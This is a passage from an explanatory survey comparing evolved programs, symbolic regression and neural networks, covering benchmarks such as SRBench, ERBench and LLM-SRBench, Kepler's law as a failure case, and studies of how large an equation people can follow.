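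In the first task, each event has a time and a type, as in a log of taxi trips or online purchases. The evolved program receives some example sequences and the start of a new one. From the examples, it counts how often each type of event follows each other type and averages the gaps between events. It predicts the time of the next event by mixing the most recent gaps with the average gap that follows events of the latest type. To predict the type, it combines the counts from the new sequence with those from the examples.

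Berghaus compared the program with CDiff, a neural network that needs separate training for each dataset, and FIM-PP, a network pretrained on 14.4 million synthetic events. Each method predicted five events in a row. The table shows the distance between the predicted and actual events on four of the five datasets, so lower is better.

| Method | Taxi | Stack Overflow | Amazon | Retweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
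| CDiff | 5.97 | 10.74 | 9.48 | 15.86 |
| FIM-PP, no further training | 6.77 | 11.52 | 11.12 | 15.75 |
| FIM-PP, trained further on each dataset | 4.08 | 10.35 | 10.03 | 15.65 |
| Evolved program | 4.05 | 11.65 | 10.93 | 15.56 |

The program did as well as the best network on the taxi and retweet data. Its distance was about 13% greater than the best network's on Stack Overflow and 15% greater on Amazon. One evaluation of the program took five seconds on a single processor core, while FIM-PP took 964 seconds on a powerful graphics processor.

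Berghaus had evolved this program on small samples of the same datasets. A stricter test used medical records with 75 types of event, whereas the data used in the search had at most 22. The program predicted the type of the next event correctly 87.8% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the best of five networks trained on those records. It was worse at predicting the time, with a typical error of 0.89 against 0.72 for the best network. A second program, which Berghaus had evolved only on synthetic data, got the type right 83.1% of the time, less often than any of the networks. Most networks of this kind have one output for each type of event they were trained on, so they can't easily handle new types, but a program that counts events can handle any number of types.

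The second task involves systems that jump between states at random, such as an ion channel in a cell that opens and closes. The evolved program divides the number of exits from each state by the total time spent in it. If a channel is closed for 50 seconds in total and opens ten times, the rate is 0.2 openings per second. The program also smooths the counts and filters out noise. On three of four datasets, simulations based on its rates matched the data more closely than simulations based on rates from two neural networks, and on the fourth all three were about equal. One of these datasets has known true rates, and on it the pretrained network FIM-MJP was more accurate for two of the three parameters, with errors of 1% and 2% compared with the program's 4% and 6%.

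Exits divided by time is the textbook estimate of such a rate, so the search had mostly assembled known statistics. Berghaus suggests that programs do well partly because they can calculate such quantities exactly, while a network has to learn to approximate them. The language models also started with knowledge of statistics that a new network lacks, so the comparison of training data is somewhat uneven. Berghaus had led the development of both pretrained networks, so he is unlikely to have chosen them because they were easy to beat.

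### Predicting an animal's next choice

Psychologists have long tried to write down how people and animals learn from rewards. In a common experiment, called a bandit task, a rat chooses between two ports again and again while the chance of a reward at each one slowly changes. A classic model keeps a value v for each port and updates it after a reward r:

v = v + a × (r − v)

Here a is the rat's learning rate. If v is 0.5, a is 0.2 and the reward is 1, v rises to 0.6. The model predicts that the rat will usually choose the port with the higher value.

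A recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from each choice to the next, usually predicts behaviour better than these hand-made models, but the numbers in its memory have no obvious meaning. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) used FunSearch to look for programs instead. The programs beat the best hand-made model for each of three species, but were not yet as good as networks. *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the work that covered only rats, reported that a simple neural network predicted significantly better than the programs did.

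A team with many of the same members then replaced FunSearch with AlphaEvolve and closed most of the gap. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) describe their system, DataDIVER, in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*. It scores a program by the geometric mean of the probabilities the program gave to the subjects' actual choices. For example, a program that gave two actual choices probabilities of 90% and 40% would score √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%. The researchers evolved the programs on half of the subjects in each dataset and tested them on the other half. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

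| Subjects and task | Best-fitting programs against hand-made model | Best-fitting programs against recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| People, four options | +5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats, two options | +0.50 | no significant difference |
| Fruit flies, two options | +0.51 | +0.14 |
| Monkeys, three options | +0.47 | +1.0 |
| Rats, two-step task | +1.4 | +0.17 |

Averaged over the five datasets, the programs and networks performed almost equally well. The programs beat the network on the monkey data, but this is weak evidence in their favor because the network did worse there than even the hand-made model, probably because it had too little data. On the human data, where the programs improved most on the hand-made model, the network was still clearly better.

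These best-fitting programs were long, repetitive and hard to follow. Kasenberg and colleagues measured their complexity by Halstead effort, which estimates the mental work of understanding a program by counting its operators (such as + and =) and operands (variables and constants):

effort = [N × log₂(η₁ + η₂)] × [(η₁ / 2) × (N₂ / η₂)]

N is the total number of operators and operands, N₂ is the number of operands, and η₁ and η₂ are the numbers of distinct operators and distinct operands. Ignoring the brackets, the learning rule above has four operators, all distinct, and five operands, three of them distinct, so its effort is about 84. Writing the same line twice doubles N and N₂ and raises the effort to about 337. Because effort grows much faster than length, the best-fitting programs had 12.7 times the effort of the hand-made models but only 2.7 times as many lines.

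DataDIVER therefore has a second stage, which searches for the simplest program that scores above a fixed minimum. Kasenberg and colleagues set three minimums, which required a program to keep 50%, 75% or 90% of the best program's gain over the hand-made model.

| Gain the program must keep | Effort, relative to the best-fitting program | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | often not fully understandable |
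| 75% | 14% | understandable with moderate effort |
| 50% | 9.8% | easy to understand |

Choosing a program that is easy to understand may therefore lose as much as half of the gain, which would be about 2.9 percentage points on the human data and no more than about 0.7 on any other dataset. Still, 54 of 58 evolved programs beat the hand-made models significantly, and the simplest group had effort scores about half those of the hand-made models.

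The simpler programs also gave the researchers ideas to test. Programs for the human data implied that people remember only the latest reward from the option they have just chosen, while their estimates for the other options drift towards the recent average. If so, a high reward on the last turn should make people repeat their choice, but high rewards before that should make them switch. The researchers went back to the data and found this pattern. They caution that the programs are only candidate explanations and may not match what the brain does.

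Some networks are also small enough to study. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025), Ji-An, Benna and Mattar found that networks with only one to four units often outperform classical cognitive models. A researcher who wants to understand behaviour can therefore use a small network instead of a program or a large network.

### Fitting equations to a trained network

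Symbolic distillation combines the two approaches by training a network first and then searching for equations that reproduce what it computes. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues did this in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020) with graph networks, which model objects that affect one another. In a graph network, one small network takes a pair of objects and outputs a list of numbers, called a message. The graph network adds up the messages that reach each object, and a second small network turns the total into a prediction, such as the object's acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, since the bodies in each pair exert forces on each other, the forces on a body add up, and the total divided by the body's mass gives its acceleration.

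Distillation takes four steps. Cranmer and colleagues first trained the graph network, with a penalty that pushed unneeded numbers in the messages towards zero. They then recorded the inputs and outputs of the small networks. They used Eureqa to fit an equation to each small network separately, choosing between short and long equations with a score much like PySR's. Finally, they replaced the small networks with the equations and refitted the constants to the original data.

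Splitting the problem helps here for the same reason it does in AI Feynman. If each of two parts could be any of a billion equations, searching for both at once means considering 10¹⁸ combinations, but searching for them one at a time means considering two billion equations.

The method depends on how the network arranges its calculations. Cranmer and colleagues simulated particles under known forces and checked whether the messages corresponded to those forces. In an ordinary graph network with 100 numbers per message, they found almost no correspondence (R² of at most 0.036). With the penalty, R² was above 0.97 in six of eight simulations but close to zero in the two with electric charges. When they instead limited each message to two or three numbers, to match the dimensions of the simulated space, R² was at least 0.947 in all eight. The searches then recovered many, but not all, of the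 force laws.

The team also tried the method on a problem with no known answer. They used a simulation of the universe with 215,854 clumps of dark matter, called halos, and predicted how dense the matter around each halo is from the halos nearby. The distilled formula for halo i is

density = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃ Mᵢ)

where e is the sum, over each neighbouring halo j, of

(C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆ × distance)^C₇)

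M is a halo's mass and the seven Cs are fitted constants. The formula adds up the neighbours' masses and gives less weight to distant ones. Its average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

Cranmer and colleagues removed the densest 20% of halos and repeated the whole process on the rest. The search found a formula of the same form. They then tested both the network and the formula on the halos they had left out.

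| | Average error, training halos | Average error, denser halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Distilled formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

On the training halos, the formula's error was 28% higher than the network's. On the denser halos it was 37% lower, because the network's error more than doubled while the formula's rose by only a tenth. This is the clearest case here of a readable model being less accurate than a network on familiar data but more accurate on unfamiliar data, though it comes from a single dataset with a single split. Overfitting may also account for some of the network's lead on the training halos.

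### Too many inputs

Distillation works less well without a physical law to find. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the algorithms that train reinforcement learning agents. Researchers normally design these algorithms by hand, but a computer can learn parts of them, such as the optimiser, which sets how much each of the agent's weights changes after each round of experience.

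Goldie and colleagues compared several ways of producing these parts. They trained neural networks to do the job, then used PySR to distil some of the networks into formulas. They also asked OpenAI's language model o3-mini to write code, starting from a standard algorithm and using test scores to improve it. The agents trained on a simulated four-legged robot, simple video games or grid worlds, and the researchers then tested the algorithms on tasks not used in training.

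| Learned part | Inputs | Formula distilled with PySR | Code from the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that discourages large changes in behaviour | 7 | similar to the network | worst on training tasks, best on new ones |
| Simple optimiser | 8 | poor | best on both |
| Optimiser with extra information | 20 | failed | failed |
| The same optimiser with a memory | 20 | not tried | better than the network on new tasks |
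| Rule for updating behaviour, with a memory | 19 | not tried | not tried |

With 20 inputs, PySR returned simple formulas that were almost constant. The language model also failed to use the extra information well, even with an explanation of each input, and many of its programs crashed. Goldie and colleagues did not try PySR on the parts with a memory. Giving it the last 20 steps of 19 inputs would have required 380 variables, far more than symbolic regression can handle.

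The language model's successes are less impressive than they look in the table. Its rule for discouraging large changes was close to PPO, the standard algorithm it had started from, and its best optimiser in the fourth row was nearly the same as Adam, another standard algorithm. Its optimisers also used a learning rate tuned for each task, an advantage the networks did not have. But o3-mini was a small model from early 2025, and current models might well handle more inputs. Goldie and colleagues trained each algorithm only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

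The researchers rated the networks' interpretability as bad, the formulas' as medium and the language model's code as good. The formulas scored lower than the code because PySR had filled them with constants that made it hard to see what the formulas did. The researchers had also turned off PySR's usual trade-off between size and accuracy, because training with the most accurate formula consistently produced better agents.

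Goldie and colleagues concluded that distilling a network into a formula is unlikely to improve its performance, which seems to conflict with the dark matter result. One possible reason is that gravity follows a short law and a good optimiser may not. Another is that distillation can help even when the result is not readable. When Goldie and colleagues distilled networks into new ones of the same size, the new networks sometimes outperformed the originals on new tasks. Cranmer and colleagues did not try this, so part of their formula's advantage on dense halos might have come from distillation rather than from the short equation.

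### Readable code around an opaque network

In these tests, 20 inputs were too many for PySR, and a small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Nobody has found a short program that can describe photographs or hold a conversation as well as a neural network. In vision and language, program search therefore produces code that trains a network, runs it or makes it faster, but the network remains a black box.

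Researchers found Lion, a short, readable optimiser for training neural networks, by evolving programs. Goldie and colleagues note that a single run of that search evaluated 30,000 functions. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve a rule that divides large matrix multiplications into pieces suited to Google's chips. The new rule made the operation 23% faster on average and cut the training time of Gemini, Google's language model, by 1%. Engineers can read the rule, but it has no bearing on how Gemini answers a question.

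Code found by program search is not always easy to read. AlphaEvolve sped up a core part of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, by 32%. It did this by editing compiler-generated code in a format that developers use for debugging and don't normally edit. Human experts had to confirm that the final version was correct for every possible input.

*Evolving Loop Programs* (2026) uses search to change how a trained network runs without changing its weights. A transformer is a stack of blocks, and data normally passes through each block once. In this search, a language model writes programs that run some blocks several times, combine the results, and reuse earlier calculations to reduce computation. For images, the search tested 80 candidate programs over nine rounds.

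One of the image generators normally builds a picture in 50 steps. The evolved program uses six, with most of the extra passes in the early steps, when the layout takes shape. Each step takes about 60% more computation, but the total falls by a factor of 5.19. The generator's score on GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their descriptions, rose from 38.6% to 44.4%. A second generator, which its developers had trained with repeated blocks, improved from 79.4% to 83.4% with the same number of steps and slightly less computation. The language model Qwen3-4B improved less, from 63.8% to 65.5% on 4,145 questions in science and other subjects.

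A person reading such a program can see which blocks run twice, but not what those blocks compute or why a second pass improves the picture, because that depends on the network's weights.

### Which comparisons get published?

Published cases probably make programs look better than they would on a typical task, because a team whose evolved program loses badly to a network has little reason to publish the result. These cases also tend to involve problems that suit short programs, with few inputs, a fast automatic test and often a good classical method to build on.

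Some studies took steps to limit this bias. Berghaus kept the starting programs, prompts and scoring rules fixed throughout the study, so he could not adjust them until the programs won. Kasenberg and colleagues reported the human dataset on which their programs lost. Goldie and colleagues chose parts of an algorithm with different numbers of inputs, some needing a memory and some not, so their study is the hardest test of readable methods among these cases. PySR's formulas did about as well as the network on only one of the three parts they tried it on.

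## Does a readable equation reveal what generated the data?

Most of the comparisons so far scored equations and programs on their predictions, but scientists often also want the rule that produced the data. A readable equation can predict very well without being that rule. When researchers test search methods on data generated by a known formula, the methods usually return a different formula, unless the true one is short and the data are clean.

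As with the Rashomon set, many equations can fit the same noisy data. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of x² and x² + log x. At x = 100 the first is 10,000 and the second about 10,005, a difference that slight noise would hide. At x = 0.1 they are 0.01 and about −2.3. Someone who had measured only at large values of x could not tell the two equations apart, even if the logarithm was the scientifically interesting part.

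Equations that agree within the sampled range can also diverge quickly outside it. Kahlmeyer and colleagues fitted a polynomial to the first 35 minutes of an object cooling to room temperature. The polynomial was accurate over that period but predicted that the object would later become colder than the room. An equation from PySR extrapolated better.

### Six planets and the wrong curve

Kepler's third law, published in 1619, relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the time it takes to complete an orbit. With distance a measured in Earth–Sun distances and the period P in years, the law is P = a^1.5. Aldeia and colleagues included Kepler's data in their 2025 update of SRBench. The dataset has six rows, one for each planet known at the time. One equation that came out of the benchmark was

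P = 1.98 × tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78

with a reported R² of 1.00. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 on one side and 1 on the other.

The a and P in this equation are standardised, which means that the benchmark subtracted the average from each value and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Each run trained on three-quarters of the rows, which for six planets leaves four. Suppose these were Mercury, Earth, Jupiter and Saturn, a choice that fits the equation's constants well. The standardised distance is then (distance − 4.03) / 3.68, the standardised period is (period − 10.64) / 11.80, and Kepler's law on the same scale is

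P = 0.60 × (a + 1.10)^1.5 − 0.90

The next table converts the tanh equation's predictions back to years. Kepler did not know of the last two planets, which astronomers discovered in 1781 and 1846.

| Planet | Distance | True period (years) | Period from the tanh equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Venus | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 1.96 |
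| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.5 | 29.3 |
| Uranus | 19.2 | 84.0 | 42.6 |
| Neptune | 30.1 | 164.8 | 43.2 |

For Kepler's six planets, the tanh equation is off by at most about 0.2 years. It overestimates Mercury's year by 13%, but this hardly affects R² because Saturn's long year accounts for most of the variation. The equation fails beyond Saturn because tanh cannot exceed 1, so the predicted period never rises above about 43 years, however far away the planet is. Kepler's law gives the right period for Uranus and Neptune.

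The training data could not rule out the tanh equation. It has four constants, and a flexible curve with as many constants as there are points can usually pass through or very near all of them. A preference for short equations would have favoured Kepler's law, which has nine nodes on the standardised scale, compared with ten for the tanh equation. Physicists also have reasons beyond the six rows to trust Kepler's law, since it follows from Newton's law of gravity and the moons of Jupiter obey it too.

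### Known formulas and exact answers

The original SRBench had a separate track that measured how often a method finds the true formula. It used 130 datasets, 116 generated from formulas in the *Feynman Lectures* and 14 from textbook differential equations for systems such as a glider or a population of predators and prey. La Cava and colleagues gave each of 14 symbolic methods ten trials per dataset at four noise levels: none, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the typical size of the output.

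They count an equation g as a solution to the true formula f if g is not just a constant and one of these holds after simplification:

f − g = a, or f / g = b

where a and b are constants and b is not zero. Take Newton's formula with G = 2. Both m₁m₂/r² and 2m₁m₂/r² + 5 count as solutions, because the first is wrong only by a factor and the second only by an added constant. But 2m₁m₂/r^2.01 does not count, however closely it fits. Neither does 3m₁m₂/r² + 5, which has both kinds of error. The algebra software sometimes fails to simplify a correct answer, so the true success rates may be slightly higher than the reported ones.

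Without noise, AI Feynman found the exact formula 53% of the time, compared with 27% for the next best method, GP-GOMEA. Its advantage was specific to the *Feynman Lectures* formulas, and on the 14 differential-equation datasets it did not differ significantly from the other methods. AI Feynman's developers had reported a perfect score, but La Cava and colleagues tested it under harder conditions. They did not simplify the formulas by dimensional analysis first, and they capped the training data at 10,000 rows.

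AI Feynman lost its lead once the noise in the data exceeded 1%. Four other methods then found the exact formula more often: deep symbolic regression, gplearn and two methods that reuse techniques published by Eureqa's developers.

The methods that predict best are not the best at recovering formulas. AI Feynman came last on the black-box track. Operon won that track but struggled to recover known formulas, even though many of its equations scored almost perfectly on the test data. The coefficients that Operon adds throughout an equation probably contribute to this. They help it fit almost any smooth curve, but a single unnecessary term prevents an exact match.

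### Laws from real measurements

Recovering a formula from 10,000 rows of generated data is easier than most scientific problems, so the 2025 SRBench added 12 small datasets on physical or empirical laws, with between 6 and 236 rows. Some are historical measurements, such as Edwin Hubble's distances and speeds of galaxies. Five are synthetic, with 1% to 20% noise. Aldeia and colleagues ran 25 methods 30 times on each dataset, allowing up to six hours to tune settings and one hour for the final search.

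Only ITEA, a form of genetic programming, recovered any of the first-principles laws. It found Leavitt's law, which says that the brightness of certain pulsating stars depends on the logarithm of their period, P. ITEA's equation was −0.94 log P. The equations for Hubble's data and for the Tully–Fisher relation, which links a galaxy's brightness to its rotation, came close.

Newton's law of gravity went much worse. The dataset had 30 rows with 10% noise, and the reported equation was

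0.34 × m₁ / (0.83m₂ − 0.09/m₁) + 1.13

One equation that Aldeia and colleagues reported for Newton's law of gravitation had an R² of 0.90, but it leaves out the distance and puts the second mass in the denominator. They chose which equations to report by how closely each matched the accepted law's size and accuracy, not its form, so another candidate may have looked more like Newton's formula.

On almost every dataset, no method found an equation both shorter and more accurate than the accepted law. Looking for short, accurate equations therefore seems to be a sound strategy, but the searches seldom found the law itself. A higher R² was not always a good sign. Hubble's data, for example, are so noisy that even the accepted law scores well below a perfect R², so a longer equation that scores higher has probably fitted the noise.

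### A test with hidden formulas

SRBench's formulas are public, so developers can tune their methods to them, deliberately or not. ERBench, released in June 2026, keeps 1,000 test formulas secret and publishes only data generated from them. Its website shuffles the problems, rows and columns for every request, accepts one set of answers per request, and returns only average scores. Another 10,000 formulas are public for development. ERBench defines a correct answer as SRBench does, but checks answers numerically at 1,000 random points.

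Kahlmeyer and colleagues tested five symbolic methods and linear regression with their default settings. They also measured partial success by the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct subexpressions that the true formula and the answer have in common, divided by the number that appear in either. If the true formula is (x + y) × z and the answer is (x + y) + z, they have four subexpressions in common (x, y, z and x + y) out of six, so the index is 0.67.

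| Method | Exact recovery | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| PySR | 29% | 0.49 |
| gplearn | 5% | 0.27 |
| Deep symbolic regression | 0% | 0.28 |
| Linear regression | 0% | 0.25 |
| E2E, a pretrained network that writes equations | 0% | 0.17 |
| Operon | 0% | 0.13 |

Linear regression's equations have more in common with the true formulas than Operon's do, because they are short and contain few wrong parts. Kahlmeyer and colleagues conclude that most of these methods fit curves well but recover equations poorly. Tuning might have helped some of them, since Operon's equations predicted far better in SRBench, where La Cava and colleagues tuned every method.

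PySR's success depends mostly on how long the true formula is. It recovered nearly all the *Feynman Lectures* formulas with one to three operations and almost none with more than 13. More noise lowered the recovery rate and more data raised it, but both effects were smaller than that of length.

A smaller test helps separate the limits of the data from those of the search. On 40 of the *Feynman Lectures* formulas, a method that systematically tries short expressions recovered every one from only five samples per input variable, and PySR recovered 96.5%. A small dataset can be enough to identify a formula, so when PySR misses a long one, the most likely reason is that it never found the right candidate. Kepler's planets are a harder case because the data alone are not enough to choose between two equations with four free constants each.

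### The right form with the wrong constants

An equation can also have the right form but fit badly. *SurfaceBench* (Kabra, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on 183 formulas for three-dimensional surfaces. It compared the shapes as well as the formulas, because very different formulas can describe the same surface. A sphere, for instance, is x² + y² + z² = R² in ordinary coordinates but a set of sines and cosines when written with angles.

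Exact recovery was rare, at 4% for methods based on language models and 6% for the others. Kabra and colleagues also used a looser standard, in which a language model judges whether two formulas are equivalent, allowing for different constants. For surfaces that give height as a function of x and y, OpenEvolve with GPT-4o-mini met this standard 50% of the time, and PySR 25%. But PySR's surfaces fitted much better. Its average error was 0.18 on a scale where always predicting the mean scores 1, while OpenEvolve's was 0.98 because its constants were so poor.

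The language models in these tests were small and are now old, so the 4% is weak evidence of what current models can do. The results outside the sampled range are more general. Kabra and colleagues fitted equations to inputs between −5 and 5 and tested them on inputs between −10 and 10. Methods that did well inside the original range often did much worse outside it.

### Remembering a formula instead of finding it

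A language model that returns exactly the right equation may be recalling it from memory, and *LLM-SRBench* reports signs of this. When a small Llama model worked on 100 *Feynman Lectures* problems, its error dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, whereas a real search would normally reduce the error more gradually.

LLM-SRBench guards against recall with transformed versions of known formulas and with synthetic problems. It excludes any transformed problem that a language model could solve without data. The synthetic problems combine familiar terms with invented ones. A chemical reaction rate, for example, might include the unusual term kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration. Its developers checked that each synthetic equation could be solved numerically and was new in its field, and two experts reviewed the results.

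The developers also asked models to propose equations from the problem description alone. GPT-4o-mini got 7.2% of the transformed problems right, compared with 4.5% of the synthetic physics problems and none of the synthetic problems in chemistry, biology or materials science. *From Score to Diagnosis* (2026) likewise describes the transformed problems as more open to memorisation than the synthetic ones.

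LLM-SR achieved the best early score with data, 31%, on the transformed problems. On the synthetic problems, the best score in each field ranged from 9.9% in physics to 28.1% in materials science. An equation counted as correct if it had the right form, regardless of its constants.

Later systems fit the synthetic data far better. In *Learning to Design SR Solvers*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) automatically improved the instructions and workflow of a group of agents that direct an equation search. With three small open models, the agents' equations stayed within 1% error on an average of 61% of the problems, excluding the worst 5% of test points.

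Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, did better still without a language model. They made a fixed list of 10 to 60 simple terms for each problem, depending on the number of variables. The list included powers, sines, exponentials, logarithms and some products. Their program started with the plain variables, added whichever term reduced the error most, refitted all the constants and repeated this up to five times. It was given no information about what the variables meant. The table compares it with the best published scores they found for three other methods, including SR-Scientist, an agent that analyses the data with software tools.

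| Method | Problems within the 1% limit | Correct form |
|---|---|---|
| PySR | 29.5% | 4.7% |
| LLM-SR | 41.1% | 5.4% |
| SR-Scientist | 63.6% | 7.8% |
| Fixed list of terms | 77.7% | 19.8% |

Inside the sampled range, the fixed list closely fits 77.7% of the problems. It fits 39.5% almost perfectly both inside and outside the range, and it gives the right form for only 19.8%. About three-quarters of its close fits therefore have the wrong form.

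Yao and colleagues then let a language model propose the terms. Its proposals solved 49.8% of the problems to within the 1% limit when it could see the variables' names and the scientific field, and 41.1% when it could not, so its background knowledge helped. But adding its proposals to the fixed list brought no improvement, because the list already covered most of the terms the problems needed. The synthetic problems protect against recall of whole formulas, but a high score on them does not show that a model contributed scientific knowledge.

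Scores for correct form also depend on the judge, which is usually another language model. In LLM-SRBench, GPT-4o agreed with human judges on 94.6% of 130 cases. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) nevertheless found that judges wrongly changed the constants in the true equation. It still reports single-digit scores for every method it compared. Yao and colleagues accepted an answer only if all ten judgements agreed, so their 19.8% figure is cautious.

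AgenticEvolve, whose agents run their own experiments, did much better than these scores on 12 of the synthetic problems, but that is a small sample.

### When a wrong equation is good enough

Many users don't need the true formula. Kahlmeyer and colleagues, who built a benchmark around exact recovery, accept that an approximation is sufficient for engineering. The tanh equation, for example, gives a period of 4.5 years for Ceres, a dwarf planet between Mars and Jupiter that orbits at 2.77 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. The true period is 4.6 years. A compact equation of the wrong form can work well for filling gaps between measurements, or for replacing a slow simulation within a range that someone has already tested. It is also easy to check and quick to run.

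A wrong equation can also give a scientist ideas. On average, about half of the subexpressions in PySR's answers on ERBench also appeared in the true formula, and one correct piece may be enough for an expert to guess the rest. But taking ideas from a wrong equation is riskier than using it to fill gaps. Anyone who used the 2025 benchmark's gravity equation to decide which variables matter would have wrongly concluded that distance doesn't matter.

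An equation's form matters much more when someone wants to predict beyond the data, work out what would happen if conditions changed, or explain why the system behaves as it does. Physicists know where the classical formula for kinetic energy stops working, but a search doesn't show where the equation it returns will stop working.

Researchers can guard against a wrong equation by holding back the most extreme measurements and testing the equation on them. Testing the tanh equation on Uranus, for example, would have shown that it was wrong. In LLM-SRBench, the methods that found the correct form more often also predicted better outside the sampled range. The test can't catch every error, since x² and x² + log x become harder to tell apart as x grows.

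## How large can an equation grow before people stop following it?

People can easily follow an unfamiliar equation with about seven nodes (operations, variables and constants), but they often struggle with ten or more. Symbolic regression regularly returns equations of 10 to 50 nodes. Nesting also matters, since a short equation with one function inside another can be harder to follow than a longer one made of plain arithmetic. Some long equations have a much shorter equivalent that the search failed to return.

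### Writing a formula from memory

In *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data*, Icke and Rosenberg (2012) showed 25 formulas to 20 people who had or were studying for graduate degrees in fields such as physics, biology and accounting. Each formula stayed on the screen for ten seconds. The participants then wrote it down from memory and rated how hard it was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 1 (very difficult). The table gives six of the formulas and their median ratings.

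| Formula | Size | Rating | Correct copies (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2t + uy | 7 | 0.25 | 20 |
| (t + u + x) × (y − z) | 9 | 0.375 | 13 |
| log x + log y − log t − log x | 11 | 0.375 | 12 |
| (t × x)/u − (y − z)/x | 11 | 0.625 | 2 |
| (log t × √u + (t + x) − y²) / (t × z) | 16 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.1t + 0.5u + 0.2z + 0.4y + 0.3x | 19 | 0.75 | 1 |

Every formula of up to seven nodes had a rating of 0.3 or lower, and at least 16 of the 20 people copied it correctly. For formulas of eight to ten nodes, that number fell to between 6 and 13. Size alone accounted for 79% of the variation in the ratings. Much of the rest depended on structure, since people found deeply nested formulas harder and formulas made of a few compact groups easier.

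This was partly a test of memory, and someone with a pencil and more than ten seconds could work through a much longer formula. A person can also copy a formula correctly without understanding it. In the formula with four logarithms, log x is added once and subtracted once, so a person could copy it perfectly without noticing that it reduces to log y − log t.

### Predicting what a formula does

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) tested understanding more directly in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*. In their online survey, 334 people each answered eight multiple-choice questions. Half the questions were about a formula's output. In one, people chose which of four numbers is closest to (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. The answer is −41. The other half were about a formula's behaviour, such as whether the output stays within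 limits as one variable changes. People also stated how confident they were in each answer.

The researchers grouped formulas with similar features and multiplied each group's share of correct answers by its average confidence. They then fitted an equation to the results, on a scale where 100 means that everyone was right and fully confident:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × functions − 4.5 × nestings

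"Functions" means operations other than addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, such as sines, square roots and powers. "Nestings" is the number of times one function applies directly to another. Adding one more variable with a plus sign therefore lowers the score by 0.9 points, putting a sine around a sum lowers it by 4.1, and putting a sine around another function lowers it by 8.6.

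| Formula | Size | Operations | Functions | Nestings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x + 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 77.1 |
| c × m₁ × m₂ / (r × r) | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 75.3 |
| sin(log x) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 66.2 |
| sin x + cos x × √x | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 64.8 |
| sin(cos(√x)) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 57.6 |

The formula sin(log x) scores well below Newton's law of gravity, even though it is the shortest in the table and Newton's law is three times as long. The survey contained no logarithms, so this score assumes that people find them about as hard as the other functions. The last two rows are based on an argument that de França, Virgolin and colleagues make in *SRBench++*, an extension of the SRBench benchmark. They point out that a chain of three functions has only four nodes but can be harder to reason about than an eight-node formula that uses the same functions side by side.

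The scores are rough. The equation was fitted to 73 data points and explained about 55% of the variation in groups not used in the fitting (a test R² of 0.545). Its average error was 26%, so it is better at showing which features make formulas hard to follow than at ranking two particular formulas. The respondents came mainly from the researchers' own institutions and from social media, including a forum for people who enjoy mathematics, so the general public would probably do worse.

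The survey also provides little evidence about long equations, because its formulas were random trees with a maximum depth of four, which allows at most 31 nodes. The fitted equation gives a score of 57.3 for a 49-node formula made only of arithmetic, almost the same as for sin(cos(√x)). That is hard to believe, because working out 24 operations by hand leaves far more room for mistakes than working out three.

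*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports a study that asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output and how it would change with a different input. As the number of operations rose, people took longer and made more errors. However, the models were decision trees, logistic regressions and neural networks, not equations from a search.

Virgolin and colleagues then used their score in a genetic programming search. One version searched for formulas with low error and a high score, the other for low error and few nodes. The most accurate formulas from the first version had significantly lower error on new data than those from the second for nine of 13 datasets. They contained fewer functions and less nesting but were often longer, sometimes about twice as long, so the extra length may explain some of the gain in accuracy. The researchers read the formulas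 themselves and judged those from the first version easier to interpret, but did not test them on other people.

### An expert judges COVID-19 forecasts

People who use equations at work usually know what the variables mean. De França and colleagues therefore included a realistic task in their 2022 competition. Each method had to predict COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York State two weeks ahead. An infectious disease expert then rated each method's best models from 1 to 5 for trustworthiness.

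The organisers combined the trust ratings with accuracy and simplicity into an overall score. uDSR, a descendant of deep symbolic regression that also uses genetic programming, came first of eight with 5.75. PySR came sixth with 4.17, and the pretrained network E2E came last with 2.72. uDSR's equation for deaths was a fairly simple weighted sum with one interaction between variables, and the organisers considered it plausible.

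This is weak evidence about size. The only expert was an author of the paper and could see each method's name, accuracy and prediction graphs, so a high rating could reflect a good forecast as much as a clear equation. The expert also examined the equation itself only when it was a reasonable length. De França and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models was difficult even for a specialist, who first had to decide what "interpretable" meant.

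### How long are the equations that searches return?

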